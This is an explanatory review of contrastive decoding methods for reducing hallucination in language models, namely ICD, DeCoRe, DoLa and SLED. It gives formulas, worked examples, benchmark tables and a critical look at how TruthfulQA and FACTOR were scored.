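Lee, Park and Lim (2026) point out in *Two Views, Two Strengths* that the effect of a contrast depends on where the subtracted distribution comes from. In context-aware decoding, for example, both distributions come from the same model, but only one prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. The difference between the distributions shows what the passage contributes, and amplifying it makes the model follow the passage more closely. Across six models, this raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted what the model had memorised, and lowered them by 2.1 points when the passage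 agreed with it.

That method concerns facts in the prompt. For facts stored in the model, the ideal amateur would match the expert in everything except factual accuracy. A smaller model is a poor approximation because it is also worse at reasoning and following instructions. Some researchers have therefore made a weaker version of the expert to use as the amateur.

### Training a copy to hallucinate

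Induce-then-contrast decoding, or ICD, trains the weak model to make things up. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, had ChatGPT rewrite true statements as false ones that read equally well. For instance, "ACL 2024 will be held in Bangkok", about a conference, might become "ACL 2024 will be held in Singapore". They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on false examples, and during decoding they subtracted its predictions:

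score(x) = w · log p_original(x) − log p_hallucinating(x)

The plausibility constraint applies as before. With w = 1, this is the original formula for contrastive decoding, and a larger w gives the original model more influence. The weight follows earlier work by O'Brien and Lewis. They found that contrastive decoding can improve reasoning, contrary to the GSM8K results for LLaMA. ICD trains only the auxiliary copy and keeps the answering model's parameters fixed.

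For TruthfulQA, Zhang, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the copy on 10,000 hallucinated answers from HaluEval. They also tried two weak models that needed no such training. One was the same chat model with a prompt that told it to mislead, and the other was the base model from which the chat model was made. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model were as follows:

| Weak model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
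|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| Chat model with a misleading prompt | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| Base model | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| Copy fine-tuned to hallucinate | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

The fine-tuned copy raised MC1 by 8.7 points. This put the 7B model well ahead of the 70B Llama 2 chat model with greedy decoding, which scored 37.7%. MC1 and MC3 rose with MC2, so a change in the spread of the scores can't explain the gain. In the same tests, ordinary contrastive decoding, which subtracted the 7B chat model from the 70B one, lowered MC1 from 37.7% to 33.7%.

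It is less clear that the improvement comes from better recall of facts. The base model was not trained on false answers, yet subtracting it produced almost half of the MC1 gain. A chat model differs from its base model in tone and caution as well as accuracy, and the contrast amplifies all these differences. The fine-tuned copy could have a similar problem, because the hallucinated answers in HaluEval are much longer than the correct ones, so a copy trained on them learns their style as well as their falsehoods. If that style is also more assertive, subtracting it would favour answers that begin with a denial, which are more often true on TruthfulQA. The experiment can't separate this effect from better recall.

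The gain was much smaller when the model had to write. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this with FActScore, which splits a generated biography into single claims and checks each against a reference source. For this test, they fine-tuned the copy on 3,500 false biographies written by ChatGPT. ICD raised the share of correct claims from 63.8% to 66.3%, while the share of requests the model answered fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.1%. DoLa lowered the share of correct claims to 61.3%. Ordinary contrastive decoding lowered it from 64.4% to 60.3% for the 70B model, but that model also answered more requests (62% instead of 51%), which may have included harder ones. ICD did little damage elsewhere, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, falling from 46.4% to 46.0%.

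This approach takes more preparation and computation than ordinary contrastive decoding with a small amateur. It requires false examples for fine-tuning the copy, and the copies for TruthfulQA and for biographies used different data. A second model as large as the first also has to run at every token, which roughly doubles the computation and requires memory for both. *DHI* (2026) avoids the need for false examples by changing the training objective so that a model learns to hallucinate from factual data, but it still requires training the weak model.

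### Switching off the heads that retrieve information

DeCoRe makes a weak version of the model without any training. It turns off some of the model's attention heads, the parts of each transformer layer that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The heads it turns off, known as retrieval heads, copy relevant words from the prompt into the answer. Gema and colleagues expected a model to hallucinate more without them.

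To find the heads, they used a method that hides a short answer in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for it. Each head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the top head scored 0.94 and the tenth 0.44, and the scores fell below 0.1 before the fiftieth. DeCoRe multiplies the output of the top-scoring heads by zero and leaves the rest of the model as it is. It then combines the predictions of the normal and the masked model:

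score(x) = log p(x) + λ · [log p(x) − log p_masked(x)]

Under greedy decoding, this chooses the same token as the ICD formula with w = (1 + λ)/λ. One version of DeCoRe keeps λ constant, and another sets it to the entropy of the normal model's next-token distribution, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is higher when the model is less certain. For the expert's probabilities in the British Columbia example, λ would be about 0.83. If the model instead gave one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, λ would be only 0.06, and the contrast would almost disappear. The entropy version therefore intervenes mainly when the model is uncertain and has little effect on confident errors.

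Masking the retrieval heads impaired the model's use of information in the prompt. On NQ-Swap, where a passage states an altered answer that the model should repeat, masking ten retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 42.9%, while masking ten random heads had almost no effect. Masking retrieval heads hurt recall of stored facts no more than masking random heads did. On TriviaQA without a passage, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 54.3% with 50 retrieval heads masked and to 53.2% with 50 random heads masked. On TruthfulQA, masking 40 retrieval heads raised MC1 from 39.4% to 41.5% and MC3 from 30.3% to 34.0%, which makes the masked model an odd choice of amateur for that test.

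The results of DeCoRe follow the same division. With the entropy-based λ, accuracy on NQ-Swap rose from 60.6% to 66.1% for the 8B model and from 76.1% to 79.8% for the 70B model. Without a passage to read, the changes were negligible:

| Test without a passage | 8B, greedy | 8B, DeCoRe | 70B, greedy | 70B, DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.6 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| PopQA | 26.6 | 26.9 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
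| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 29.0 | 40.1 | 40.5 |

Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in factual recall are marginal and suggest that retrieval heads may not play a primary role in it. So DeCoRe seems to make a model stick to its prompt, and there is little reason to expect it to bring out latent knowledge.

Its TruthfulQA results are inconsistent. MC1 fell by one point for the 8B model but rose from 49.6% to 54.0% for the 70B model. The pattern reversed for free-form answers. The truthful and informative share rose from 44.6% to 53.0% for the 8B model and fell from 66.5% to 49.1% for the 70B model. The judge's treatment of refusals exaggerates both changes. Truthful and informative answers that were not refusals rose from 33.7% to 37.7% of all questions for the 8B model and fell from 34.9% to 31.0% for the 70B model.

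DeCoRe has to find the retrieval heads once for each model. It then runs both the normal and the masked model at every token, which roughly doubles the computation, as in ICD, but both versions can use the same stored weights. To save computation, Gema and colleagues also tried a masked 8B model as the amateur for the 70B model. MC1 rose to 55.3%, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by about a point, and the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction dropped from 77.5% to 61.4%. *HICD* (2025) uses the same formula as DeCoRe but weakens the model by spreading out its attention instead of switching heads off.

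## DoLa: contrasting the final layer with an early one

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, reads a weaker prediction from one of the model's early layers and subtracts it from the final layer's prediction. The model has to compute the early layers anyway, so DoLa doesn't need a second, smaller model, as contrastive decoding does, or a copy trained to hallucinate, as ICD does. Chuang and colleagues expected early predictions to reflect mostly grammar and common word patterns, with facts entering in later layers. Subtracting the early prediction should then make the facts stand out.

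### How DoLa picks a token

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. Seattle's probability is about equally high at every layer, presumably because the name fits the sentence, while Olympia's rises in the later layers. DoLa uses this difference in five steps, which it repeats for every token:

1. Run the model once and apply its output head to the hidden states of several candidate layers as well as the final layer N. This gives an early-exit distribution qⱼ for each candidate j and the usual distribution q_N. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one part of the model, such as layers 16 to 30 of a 32-layer model.
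2. Choose the candidate k whose distribution is furthest from the final one by Jensen-Shannon divergence: k = argmaxⱼ JS(q_N, qⱼ).
3. Apply the plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding with β = 0.1, so that only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability remain.
4. Give each remaining token the score log q_N(x) − log q_k(x).
5. Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, using a repetition penalty of 1.2. Then apply softmax and choose the next token.

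The table works through the Washington question with invented probabilities and two candidate layers. To simplify the divergence calculation, it treats all other tokens as one group.

| Layer | Seattle | Olympia | All other tokens | JS divergence from final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.089 |
| 28 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Final | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |

Greedy decoding would pick Seattle. DoLa contrasts the final layer with layer 18 because layer 18 diverges from it more than layer 28 does. If every other token is below the plausibility threshold of 0.045, only the two cities remain. Seattle's ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 and Olympia's is 0.35 / 0.05 = 7. Applying softmax to the logarithms of these ratios divides each ratio by their sum, so Olympia gets 7 / 7.9, or about 0.89. Using layer 28 would also have led to Olympia, but with a probability of only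 0.60.

The repetition penalty has no effect here because neither name has appeared yet. Chuang and colleagues added it because DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences in long chains of reasoning. The usual implementation divides a positive score by the penalty and multiplies a negative one by it, so a second mention of Olympia would score 1.62 instead of 1.95.

As in contrastive decoding, the result depends on the subtracted probabilities. If layer 18 had given Seattle 0.05 and Olympia 0.10, Seattle would get 0.72. If the early layer gave every token the same probability, subtracting it would not change the tokens' order, so greedy decoding would produce the same answer as it would without the contrast.

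### Do facts enter in the later layers?

Earlier research had linked the lower layers of transformers to grammar and the higher ones to meaning, and had found "knowledge neurons" in the top layers of the older model BERT. Chuang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has 32 layers. They asked it to name the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and the year of the award. The model's predictions were still changing a lot in the top layers when it was producing "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but they hardly changed after the middle layers for words like "was" and "the" and for words copied from the question.

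They then ran the model on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a set of news texts with labelled names. For each token, they recorded which even-numbered layer differed most from the final one. Layer 0 is the embedding layer, whose output is the vector that represents the current token before any transformer layer processes it.

| Layer furthest from the final one | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
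|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 75.6% |
| 2–18 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 20–30 | 59.3% | 22.1% |

Predictions of names change late more often than predictions of other words, which fits the premise. But the table shows only that the predictions changed, not whether they changed toward the right name. News sentences often continue with a name that no model could predict, such as the scorer of a goal. Chuang and colleagues also point out that the model was given human-written text rather than its own, so it may have predicted a name where the text had an ordinary word, or the reverse.

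A later test on a newer model found much less useful information in the early layers. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The early-exit distribution that DoLa selected had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final layer. The maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early prediction was almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of its 25 most probable tokens was also in the final layer's top 25. Subtracting such a distribution rarely changes which token ranks first.

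The choice of layer didn't adapt to the token. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, DoLa consistently chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the candidates came from the upper half of the model and layer 0 when they came from the lower half.

Part of the flatness may come from the software. Yu and colleagues used the DoLa code from Hugging Face. A copy of that code applies the output head to early hidden states without the normalisation step that precedes it at the final layer. Hidden states in the early layers of Llama models tend to be small, which makes the logits small and the distributions flat.

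The early prediction can also differ from the final one in ways unrelated to facts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* that DoLa doesn't work well on non-English tasks. They attribute this to a language mismatch between the two predictions, so the contrast partly measures a change of language.

### Results on four LLaMA models

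Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with ordinary decoding on the four original LLaMA models, which are base models. Each cell in the table shows two percentages, the first for ordinary decoding and the second for DoLa.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Truth\*Info | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
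| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

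The best-known result is the rise of 12 to 17 points in Truth\*Info. For example, the 33B model originally said that the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776, but with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. It also stopped claiming that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. DoLa made another answer worse. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the model originally declined to comment, but with DoLa it said that they make it harder to hide.

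The other gains were smaller. On FACTOR, they ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points. On its Wikipedia set, they shrank from 3.6 points for the two smallest models to almost nothing for the largest. StrategyQA scores rose by 1 to 4 points. GSM8K scores rose by 1.3 to 2.8 points for the three largest models, but each of those scores has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.4 points. Still, DoLa avoided the large losses on GSM8K that contrastive decoding caused in the same models.

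Chuang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare chatbot-style answers from DoLa and ordinary decoding to 80 open-ended questions. It often rated DoLa's answers higher, especially for the 13B and 33B models. This evidence is weak, because GPT-4 sometimes gave high scores to answers that only looked detailed. On a question about the number of atoms in a grain of salt, it scored DoLa's answer 8 out of 10 and the ordinary answer 4, and rated DoLa's as more accurate. But DoLa's answer gave two different totals, both tens of millions of times too high, and wrongly put two sodium atoms in salt for every chlorine atom.

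DoLa adds little overhead because it needs only one pass through the model. In the original tests, it increased the time per token by 1% to 8% and used little extra memory. Yu and colleagues measured a larger slowdown, from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second, which is about 16% more time per token.

### What the multiple-choice gains depend on

The largest improvements in the table are on MC2, but about half of the MC2 gain for the 7B model comes from a scoring choice. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and only there, because the scores were higher without it. They also reported several variants for the same model:

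| Method, LLaMA 7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with the final softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa as reported, without it | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| Contrast with layer 0 only | 31.6 | 61.7 | 30.1 |
| Contrast with layer 30 only | 34.5 | 68.3 | 40.0 |

Leaving out the softmax can change both the order of the answers to a TruthfulQA question and the gaps between their scores. In the Washington example, softmax lowers Seattle's score from −0.11 to −2.17 and Olympia's from 1.95 to −0.12. Both fall by the same amount, so softmax can't change which city comes first. But TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences, and once two of them have diverged, softmax subtracts different amounts from their tokens. Without softmax, token scores can also be positive, so a longer answer can have a higher total just because it has more tokens.

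The plausibility constraint also affects these scores, because multiple-choice scoring covers every token of a given answer, including those below the threshold. A score of minus infinity for one token would rule out the whole answer, so Chuang and colleagues replaced it with −1000. They did the same on FACTOR.

This penalty is far larger than any ordinary difference in scores. A token with a probability of 0.001 normally adds −6.9 to an answer's total, but it adds −1000 if it falls below the threshold. An answer with one such token will nearly always rank above an answer with two, whatever the contrast does to the remaining tokens. MC2 for a question is then usually close to 0 or 1, because a gap of 1000 in log-probability gives one answer almost all the probability. The threshold depends only on the final layer, so some of the gain might come from the constraint rather than from the contrast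 with an early layer. Chuang and colleagues don't report results for the constraint alone.

However, the contrast must have some effect of its own, because MC3 is 40.0 with layer 30 and 30.1 with layer 0 even though all the variants use the same constraint.

Contrasting the final layer with layer 0, the embedding of the current token, produced 88% to 94% of DoLa's MC2 gain across the four models and 67% to 84% of its MC3 gain. This is hard to reconcile with DoLa's premise, because that embedding carries no information about the rest of the question and so can't contain a less factual version of the answer. Most of the improvement on these measures therefore doesn't require a layer in which the facts are still incomplete.

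### Does it matter which layer DoLa chooses?

DoLa's second step assumes that the best layer for the contrast is the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. The TruthfulQA results for fixed layers don't support this. For the 7B model, the best fixed layer on both halves of the questions was layer 30, the candidate closest to the output, and it beat DoLa on all three scores. The same happened with layer 38 of the 13B model, which has 40 layers. In the two larger models, fixed layers beat DoLa on only one score, MC3 for the 65B model.

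On FACTOR, a fixed layer chosen on one set and tested on the other scored higher than DoLa in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about a point or less, but DoLa scored higher in seven of eight comparisons on the reasoning tests. Chuang and colleagues prefer to choose the layer for each token because the best fixed layer varies with the data. For the 7B model, it was layer 10 in one sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 in another. Choosing a range of layers also takes only two to four trial runs, compared with 16 to 40 for testing each layer separately.

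Choosing the early layer at random gave lower accuracy on FACTOR than DoLa in all eight cases, and lower accuracy than ordinary decoding in six. The 13B model's accuracy on the Wikipedia set fell from 62.6% to 54.8%. Only the 7B model improved over ordinary decoding, by 1.0 to 1.7 points. A badly chosen layer can therefore lower accuracy considerably, but the comparison with fixed layers suggests that choosing one sensible layer in advance works about as well as choosing by divergence at every token.

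DoLa still needs some tuning, because the range of candidate layers must suit the task. Chuang and colleagues chose the highest range for TruthfulQA and the lowest for FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K. They explain that TruthfulQA answers are short and depend on a few factual words, while the other tasks involve long passages with many ordinary words, for which a low layer is a safer contrast.

The low range also makes the factual explanation less convincing for these tasks. In the CoNLL-2003 measurements, when the furthest layer was in the lower half, it was usually layer 0, the embedding layer. The model's gains on FACTOR and StrategyQA may therefore come largely from contrasting the final layer with that one.

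DoLa lowered the scores of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 335 million parameters. MC3 fell from 20.0% to 16.4%, and FACTOR accuracy from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia. Chuang and colleagues suspect that a small model learns too few facts for its layers to differ usefully. This can't be the whole explanation, because both FACTOR scores with DoLa are below the 25% expected from guessing, and a contrast without useful information should not do worse than chance.

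Another possible cause is that GPT-2 uses the same weights for its embeddings and its output head. In such a model, the prediction at layer 0 mostly repeats the current token. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for this reason when they tested MPT-7B, a model from a different family that also shares these weights. DoLa raised MPT-7B's Truth\*Info from 26.6% to 46.0% and its FACTOR scores by 1.1 and 3.3 points, with almost no change on the reasoning tests.

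### The free-form gains

The doubts about softmax and the −1000 penalty don't apply to free-form answers, because the model chooses its own tokens. DoLa also made the models refuse less often, whereas contrastive decoding had made them refuse more, so DoLa's gains on free-form answers don't come from extra refusals. The last column below shows how often an answer was truthful when the model didn't refuse, again assuming the judge model counted every refusal as truthful.

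| Model | Truthful | Refusals | Truthful without refusals | Truthful share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 27.5 → 41.5 | 28.3 → 41.8 |
| 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 32.1 → 46.7 | 34.4 → 47.7 |
| 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 24.4 → 48.2 | 39.4 → 52.5 |
| 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 31.1 → 49.5 | 38.4 → 52.0 |

The truthful share of attempted answers rose by 13 to 14 points in all four models. This is the strongest evidence for DoLa in the original experiments, although the models also attempted questions they had previously refused, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. Because the 33B model answered more often, the share of all questions it answered falsely also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%. DoLa therefore made this model worse for uses where a false answer does more harm than a refusal.

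The contrast's role in these gains is less certain, because DoLa's answers were also generated with the repetition penalty. In Hugging Face's code, the penalty applies to every token in the input, including the sample refusal in the TruthfulQA prompt, so it makes "I have no comment" less likely from the start. If the original experiments applied the penalty the same way, it could explain much of the fall in refusals.

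Yu and colleagues' results also support this. With DoLa, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were informative rose from 42% to 66%, although the early-layer predictions they measured were too flat to change many tokens. Chuang and colleagues varied the penalty only on StrategyQA and GSM8K, where it helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding. Without a similar test on TruthfulQA, it isn't clear how much of the improvement in free-form answers comes from contrasting layers.

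DoLa's gain on multiple-choice TruthfulQA is best supported for the 7B model, where MC1 rose by 6.3 points and MC3 by 9.0 even with the final softmax. In the larger models, MC1 changed by about a point or less, and the published MC2 and MC3 gains all come from scoring without the softmax. The improvements on FACTOR and the reasoning tests are mostly real but small, and they depend on a different range of layers.

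DoLa can't correct a falsehood the model learned in training, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't study how it interacts with training on human feedback, which most chat models receive. Sun tried DoLa with seven layer settings on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and all scored one to three points below greedy decoding.

### DoLa in the Transformers library

Hugging Face's Transformers library once had DoLa built in. Users could set `dola_layers` to "high" for short answers or "low" for long reasoning, following the ranges that worked best for LLaMA. In models with up to 40 layers, "high" covers the upper half of the layers and "low" the lower half. In deeper models, they cover the last 20 and first 20 layers, respectively. Hugging Face's *Generation strategies* guide recommended a repetition penalty of 1.2 and advised against using DoLa with small models such as GPT-2.

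The guide's example shows that DoLa doesn't guarantee accuracy. Asked for the world's highest peak, a 1.7-billion-parameter model correctly named Mount Everest, but added that it is called "Himalaya" in Nepali and is almost 9.5 kilometres high. The Nepali name is Sagarmatha, and the height is about 8.8 kilometres.

Hugging Face has since removed its built-in DoLa option. According to the 2025 release notes, *pypi transformers 4.56.0*, the code had already moved to a separate repository, from which users can still load it. Hugging Face's 2026 *Generation* documentation lists greedy decoding, sampling, beam search and assisted decoding as built-in methods, but not DoLa.

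The separate version works only with decoder-only models, the standard design for chatbots, and can't be combined with beam search. It skips layer 0 in models that share weights between the embeddings and the output head. Its formula for choosing a layer also differs slightly from the one Chuang and colleagues published, reversing the order of the distributions in both KL terms of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The two formulas can rank layers differently, so results from this code may not exactly match those of the published method.

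## SLED: moving the output toward an estimate built from all layers

SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding) uses the same kind of early-exit predictions as DoLa. DoLa contrasts the final layer with one early layer and ranks the plausible tokens by the difference alone, whereas SLED compares the final layer with many early layers to estimate which tokens the model's latent knowledge supports. SLED then shifts the final logits a limited distance toward that estimate, so the final layer's ranking still influences the output.

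### The three phases

Zhang and colleagues start from their finding that the final layer's predictions are closer to the truth than those of any early layer. If so, the logits move roughly toward the correct distribution between an early layer and the final one, and the direction of that move gives information about where the distribution lies.

The first phase tests each candidate token as a possible right answer. Suppose that the correct next token is i. The correct distribution, written eᵢ, then has a probability of 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Calculus gives the direction in which the early logits would have to change to make the early prediction pₙ worse as fast as possible, measured by KL divergence. That direction is pₙ − eᵢ, and the opposite direction improves the prediction. SLED measures how closely the model's actual change between the two layers matches this ideal one:

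cᵢ = cos(ℓₙ − ℓ_N, pₙ − eᵢ)

Here ℓₙ and ℓ_N are the logits at early layer n and final layer N. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SLED sets negative similarities to zero and turns the rest into probabilities, assigning higher probabilities to higher similarities. This gives one latent distribution for each early layer.

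In the second phase, SLED averages these distributions into a single estimate, q. Some layers count for more than others in the average.

The third phase moves the final logits toward q by one step of gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, but leaves the weights alone. The KL divergence from q to the final prediction p changes with the logit of token i at the rate (pᵢ − qᵢ)/τ, where τ is the temperature. Stepping against this gradient gives the update:

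new ℓᵢ = ℓᵢ − λ (pᵢ − qᵢ) / τ

The update raises a token's score if its latent probability is higher than its final probability, and lowers it if the latent probability is lower. The contrast strength λ, which Zhang and colleagues call the evolution rate, sets the size of the update. SLED updates only the k tokens with the highest final logits and gives every other token a very low score. DoLa's plausibility constraint, by contrast, keeps many tokens when the model is uncertain and sometimes only one when it is confident.

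### A worked example

The following invented numbers return to the capital of British Columbia, with one early layer and both λ and τ set to 1:

| | Vancouver | Victoria | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early logit | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Early probability | 0.748 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| Final logit | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Final probability | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.49 | 0.75 | −0.13 |
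| Latent probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New logit | 1.45 | 2.23 | −0.07 |

Greedy decoding would choose Vancouver. Only Victoria's logit changed between the two layers, rising by 1.2. The cosine similarity is therefore positive only for Victoria, so Victoria gets all the latent probability. The update subtracts each token's final probability from its logit and adds 1 to Victoria's logit, which puts Victoria ahead by 0.78.

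DoLa would also choose Victoria here, but it would give Vancouver and Toronto the same score, −0.30, because both lost the same proportion of their probability between the layers. This score doesn't reflect that Vancouver is still seven times as likely as Toronto, whereas SLED keeps them 1.52 apart.

### How far one step can move a token

Since pᵢ and qᵢ both lie between 0 and 1, no logit can move by more than λ/τ. This rules out the kind of failure that Li and colleagues saw in contrastive decoding, where a token with almost no probability scored highest because its probability under the amateur model was even lower.

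The same limit restricts which errors SLED can correct. If token b leads token a, the update closes the gap between their logits by

λ [(q_a − q_b) + (p_b − p_a)] / τ

In the best case, all the latent probability is on a. With λ and τ at 1, a can then overtake b if its logit is less than about 1.7 below b's, meaning b is at most 5.4 times as probable. With λ at 2, the limit is about 3.9, where b is 50 times as probable. Even with λ at 2, SLED would fall short in the Volvo B58 example if the first tokens of "BMW" and "Volvo" were as far apart as the full names, because it would close the gap of about 4.1 by at most 3.5.

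The formula's second term, p_b − p_a, is positive whatever the latent distribution looks like, so SLED lowers the leader relative to its rival even when q is the same for both tokens. This flattens the next-token distribution. At τ = 1, the flattening can reverse the order of two tokens only when λ is greater than 2. For example, suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the latent distribution is split evenly between them. The gap in logits is 2.2. With λ at 3, SLED shifts the gap by 2.4 and picks the less likely token, although the early layers did not favor it.

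### The developers' results

Zhang and colleagues tested SLED on Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They used mostly the same tests as DoLa: FACTOR, TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K. In the abstract of their August 2025 revision, they list Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss models with 1 to 45 billion parameters, and report that SLED consistently improved factual accuracy over existing decoding methods.

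The comparison of SLED with greedy decoding on multiple-choice TruthfulQA is fairer than the original comparison for DoLa. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax only for DoLa. Zhang and colleagues left it out for both SLED and greedy decoding, so the omission doesn't favour SLED over the baseline.

The restriction to k tokens may still affect these scores. A large fixed penalty for tokens outside the top k would favour answers that contain few of them, much as the −1000 penalty does in DoLa. Comparing SLED with greedy decoding under the same restriction would show how much the restriction affects the scores.

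SLED's advantage over DoLa on the GSM8K mathematics problems depends on which layers DoLa uses. When Zhang and colleagues let DoLa use its own subset of layers, the gap nearly closed. Most of the advantage therefore came from the choice of layers for DoLa rather than from SLED's way of combining them. Not having to choose a layer range for each task would still be a practical benefit of SLED.

Rashtchian and Juan, two of SLED's developers at Google, added results on newer models in September 2025. In tests of Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral on two datasets, SLED improved accuracy by up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa. That figure is the largest improvement among several combinations of model and dataset, so it is a poor guide to what a user should expect from any one of them. The developers found gains in both base and instruction-tuned models.

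SLED works only when the user can access the model's hidden states, as with open-weight models. Like DoLa, it needs one pass through the model, but it calculates logits at more layers. Rashtchian and Juan report that it takes about 4% longer than DoLa. How much slower SLED is than greedy decoding depends on the DoLa implementation. Chuang and colleagues measured an overhead of 1% to 8% for DoLa, but in a later test on five newer models the overhead ranged from 2% to 56%.

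### A re-run on newer models

That later test comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*. They developed a method that learns when to contrast layers and when to leave the model's output alone, and used SLED as one of the baselines. They updated SLED's code for newer models and contacted its developers for help in reproducing it. Their version came close to the published scores for Llama 2:

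| Llama 2 model | StrategyQA, published | StrategyQA, re-run | GSM8K, published | GSM8K, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 61.3 | 60.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 7B chat | 64.7 | 64.4 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| 13B base | 66.8 | 66.7 | 29.3 | 28.7 |
| 13B chat | 70.0 | 69.7 | 36.5 | 36.7 |

No score differs by more than about 0.6 points, so a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation for what happened on the newer models. These were Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and all but the first were instruction-tuned. Each cell gives the scores for greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED, in that order:

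| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful × informative | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 28.0 / 40.8 / 27.5 | 67.8 / 69.2 / 67.4 | 56.0 / 56.2 / 56.7 |
| GLM-4 | 56.1 / 48.4 / 41.9 | 69.6 / 67.4 / 70.5 | 60.1 / 57.0 / 61.0 |
| Mistral | 37.9 / 51.8 / 38.0 | 73.5 / 71.0 / 73.4 | 53.2 / 51.1 / 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 28.1 / 41.8 / 29.4 | 74.8 / 73.5 / 74.9 | 82.1 / 81.2 / 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 / 44.7 / 39.8 | 69.7 / 70.6 / 69.9 | 70.4 / 66.2 / 69.0 |

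SLED changed StrategyQA accuracy by less than a point in every model. It raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points in four models and lowered it by 1.4 in the fifth. Each GSM8K change is about one standard error of a single score or less.

On free-form TruthfulQA, SLED barely changed the scores of three models and lowered those of two. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers, not the share of answers that were both. GLM-4 lost 14 points, nearly all because the share of informative answers fell from 87.3% to 67.6%. DoLa scored 5 to 14 points higher than SLED with all five models, largely because more of its answers were informative.

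Zhang, Chen and colleagues also asked for long answers to 120 prompts from LongFact, which tests factuality by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one. With SLED, the share of correct claims changed by less than one percentage point in all five models, but the number of correct claims fell in each, by 14% for Llama 3.1, 8% for GLM-4 and at most 2% for the others. They suggest that SLED tends to end an answer early instead of adding information.

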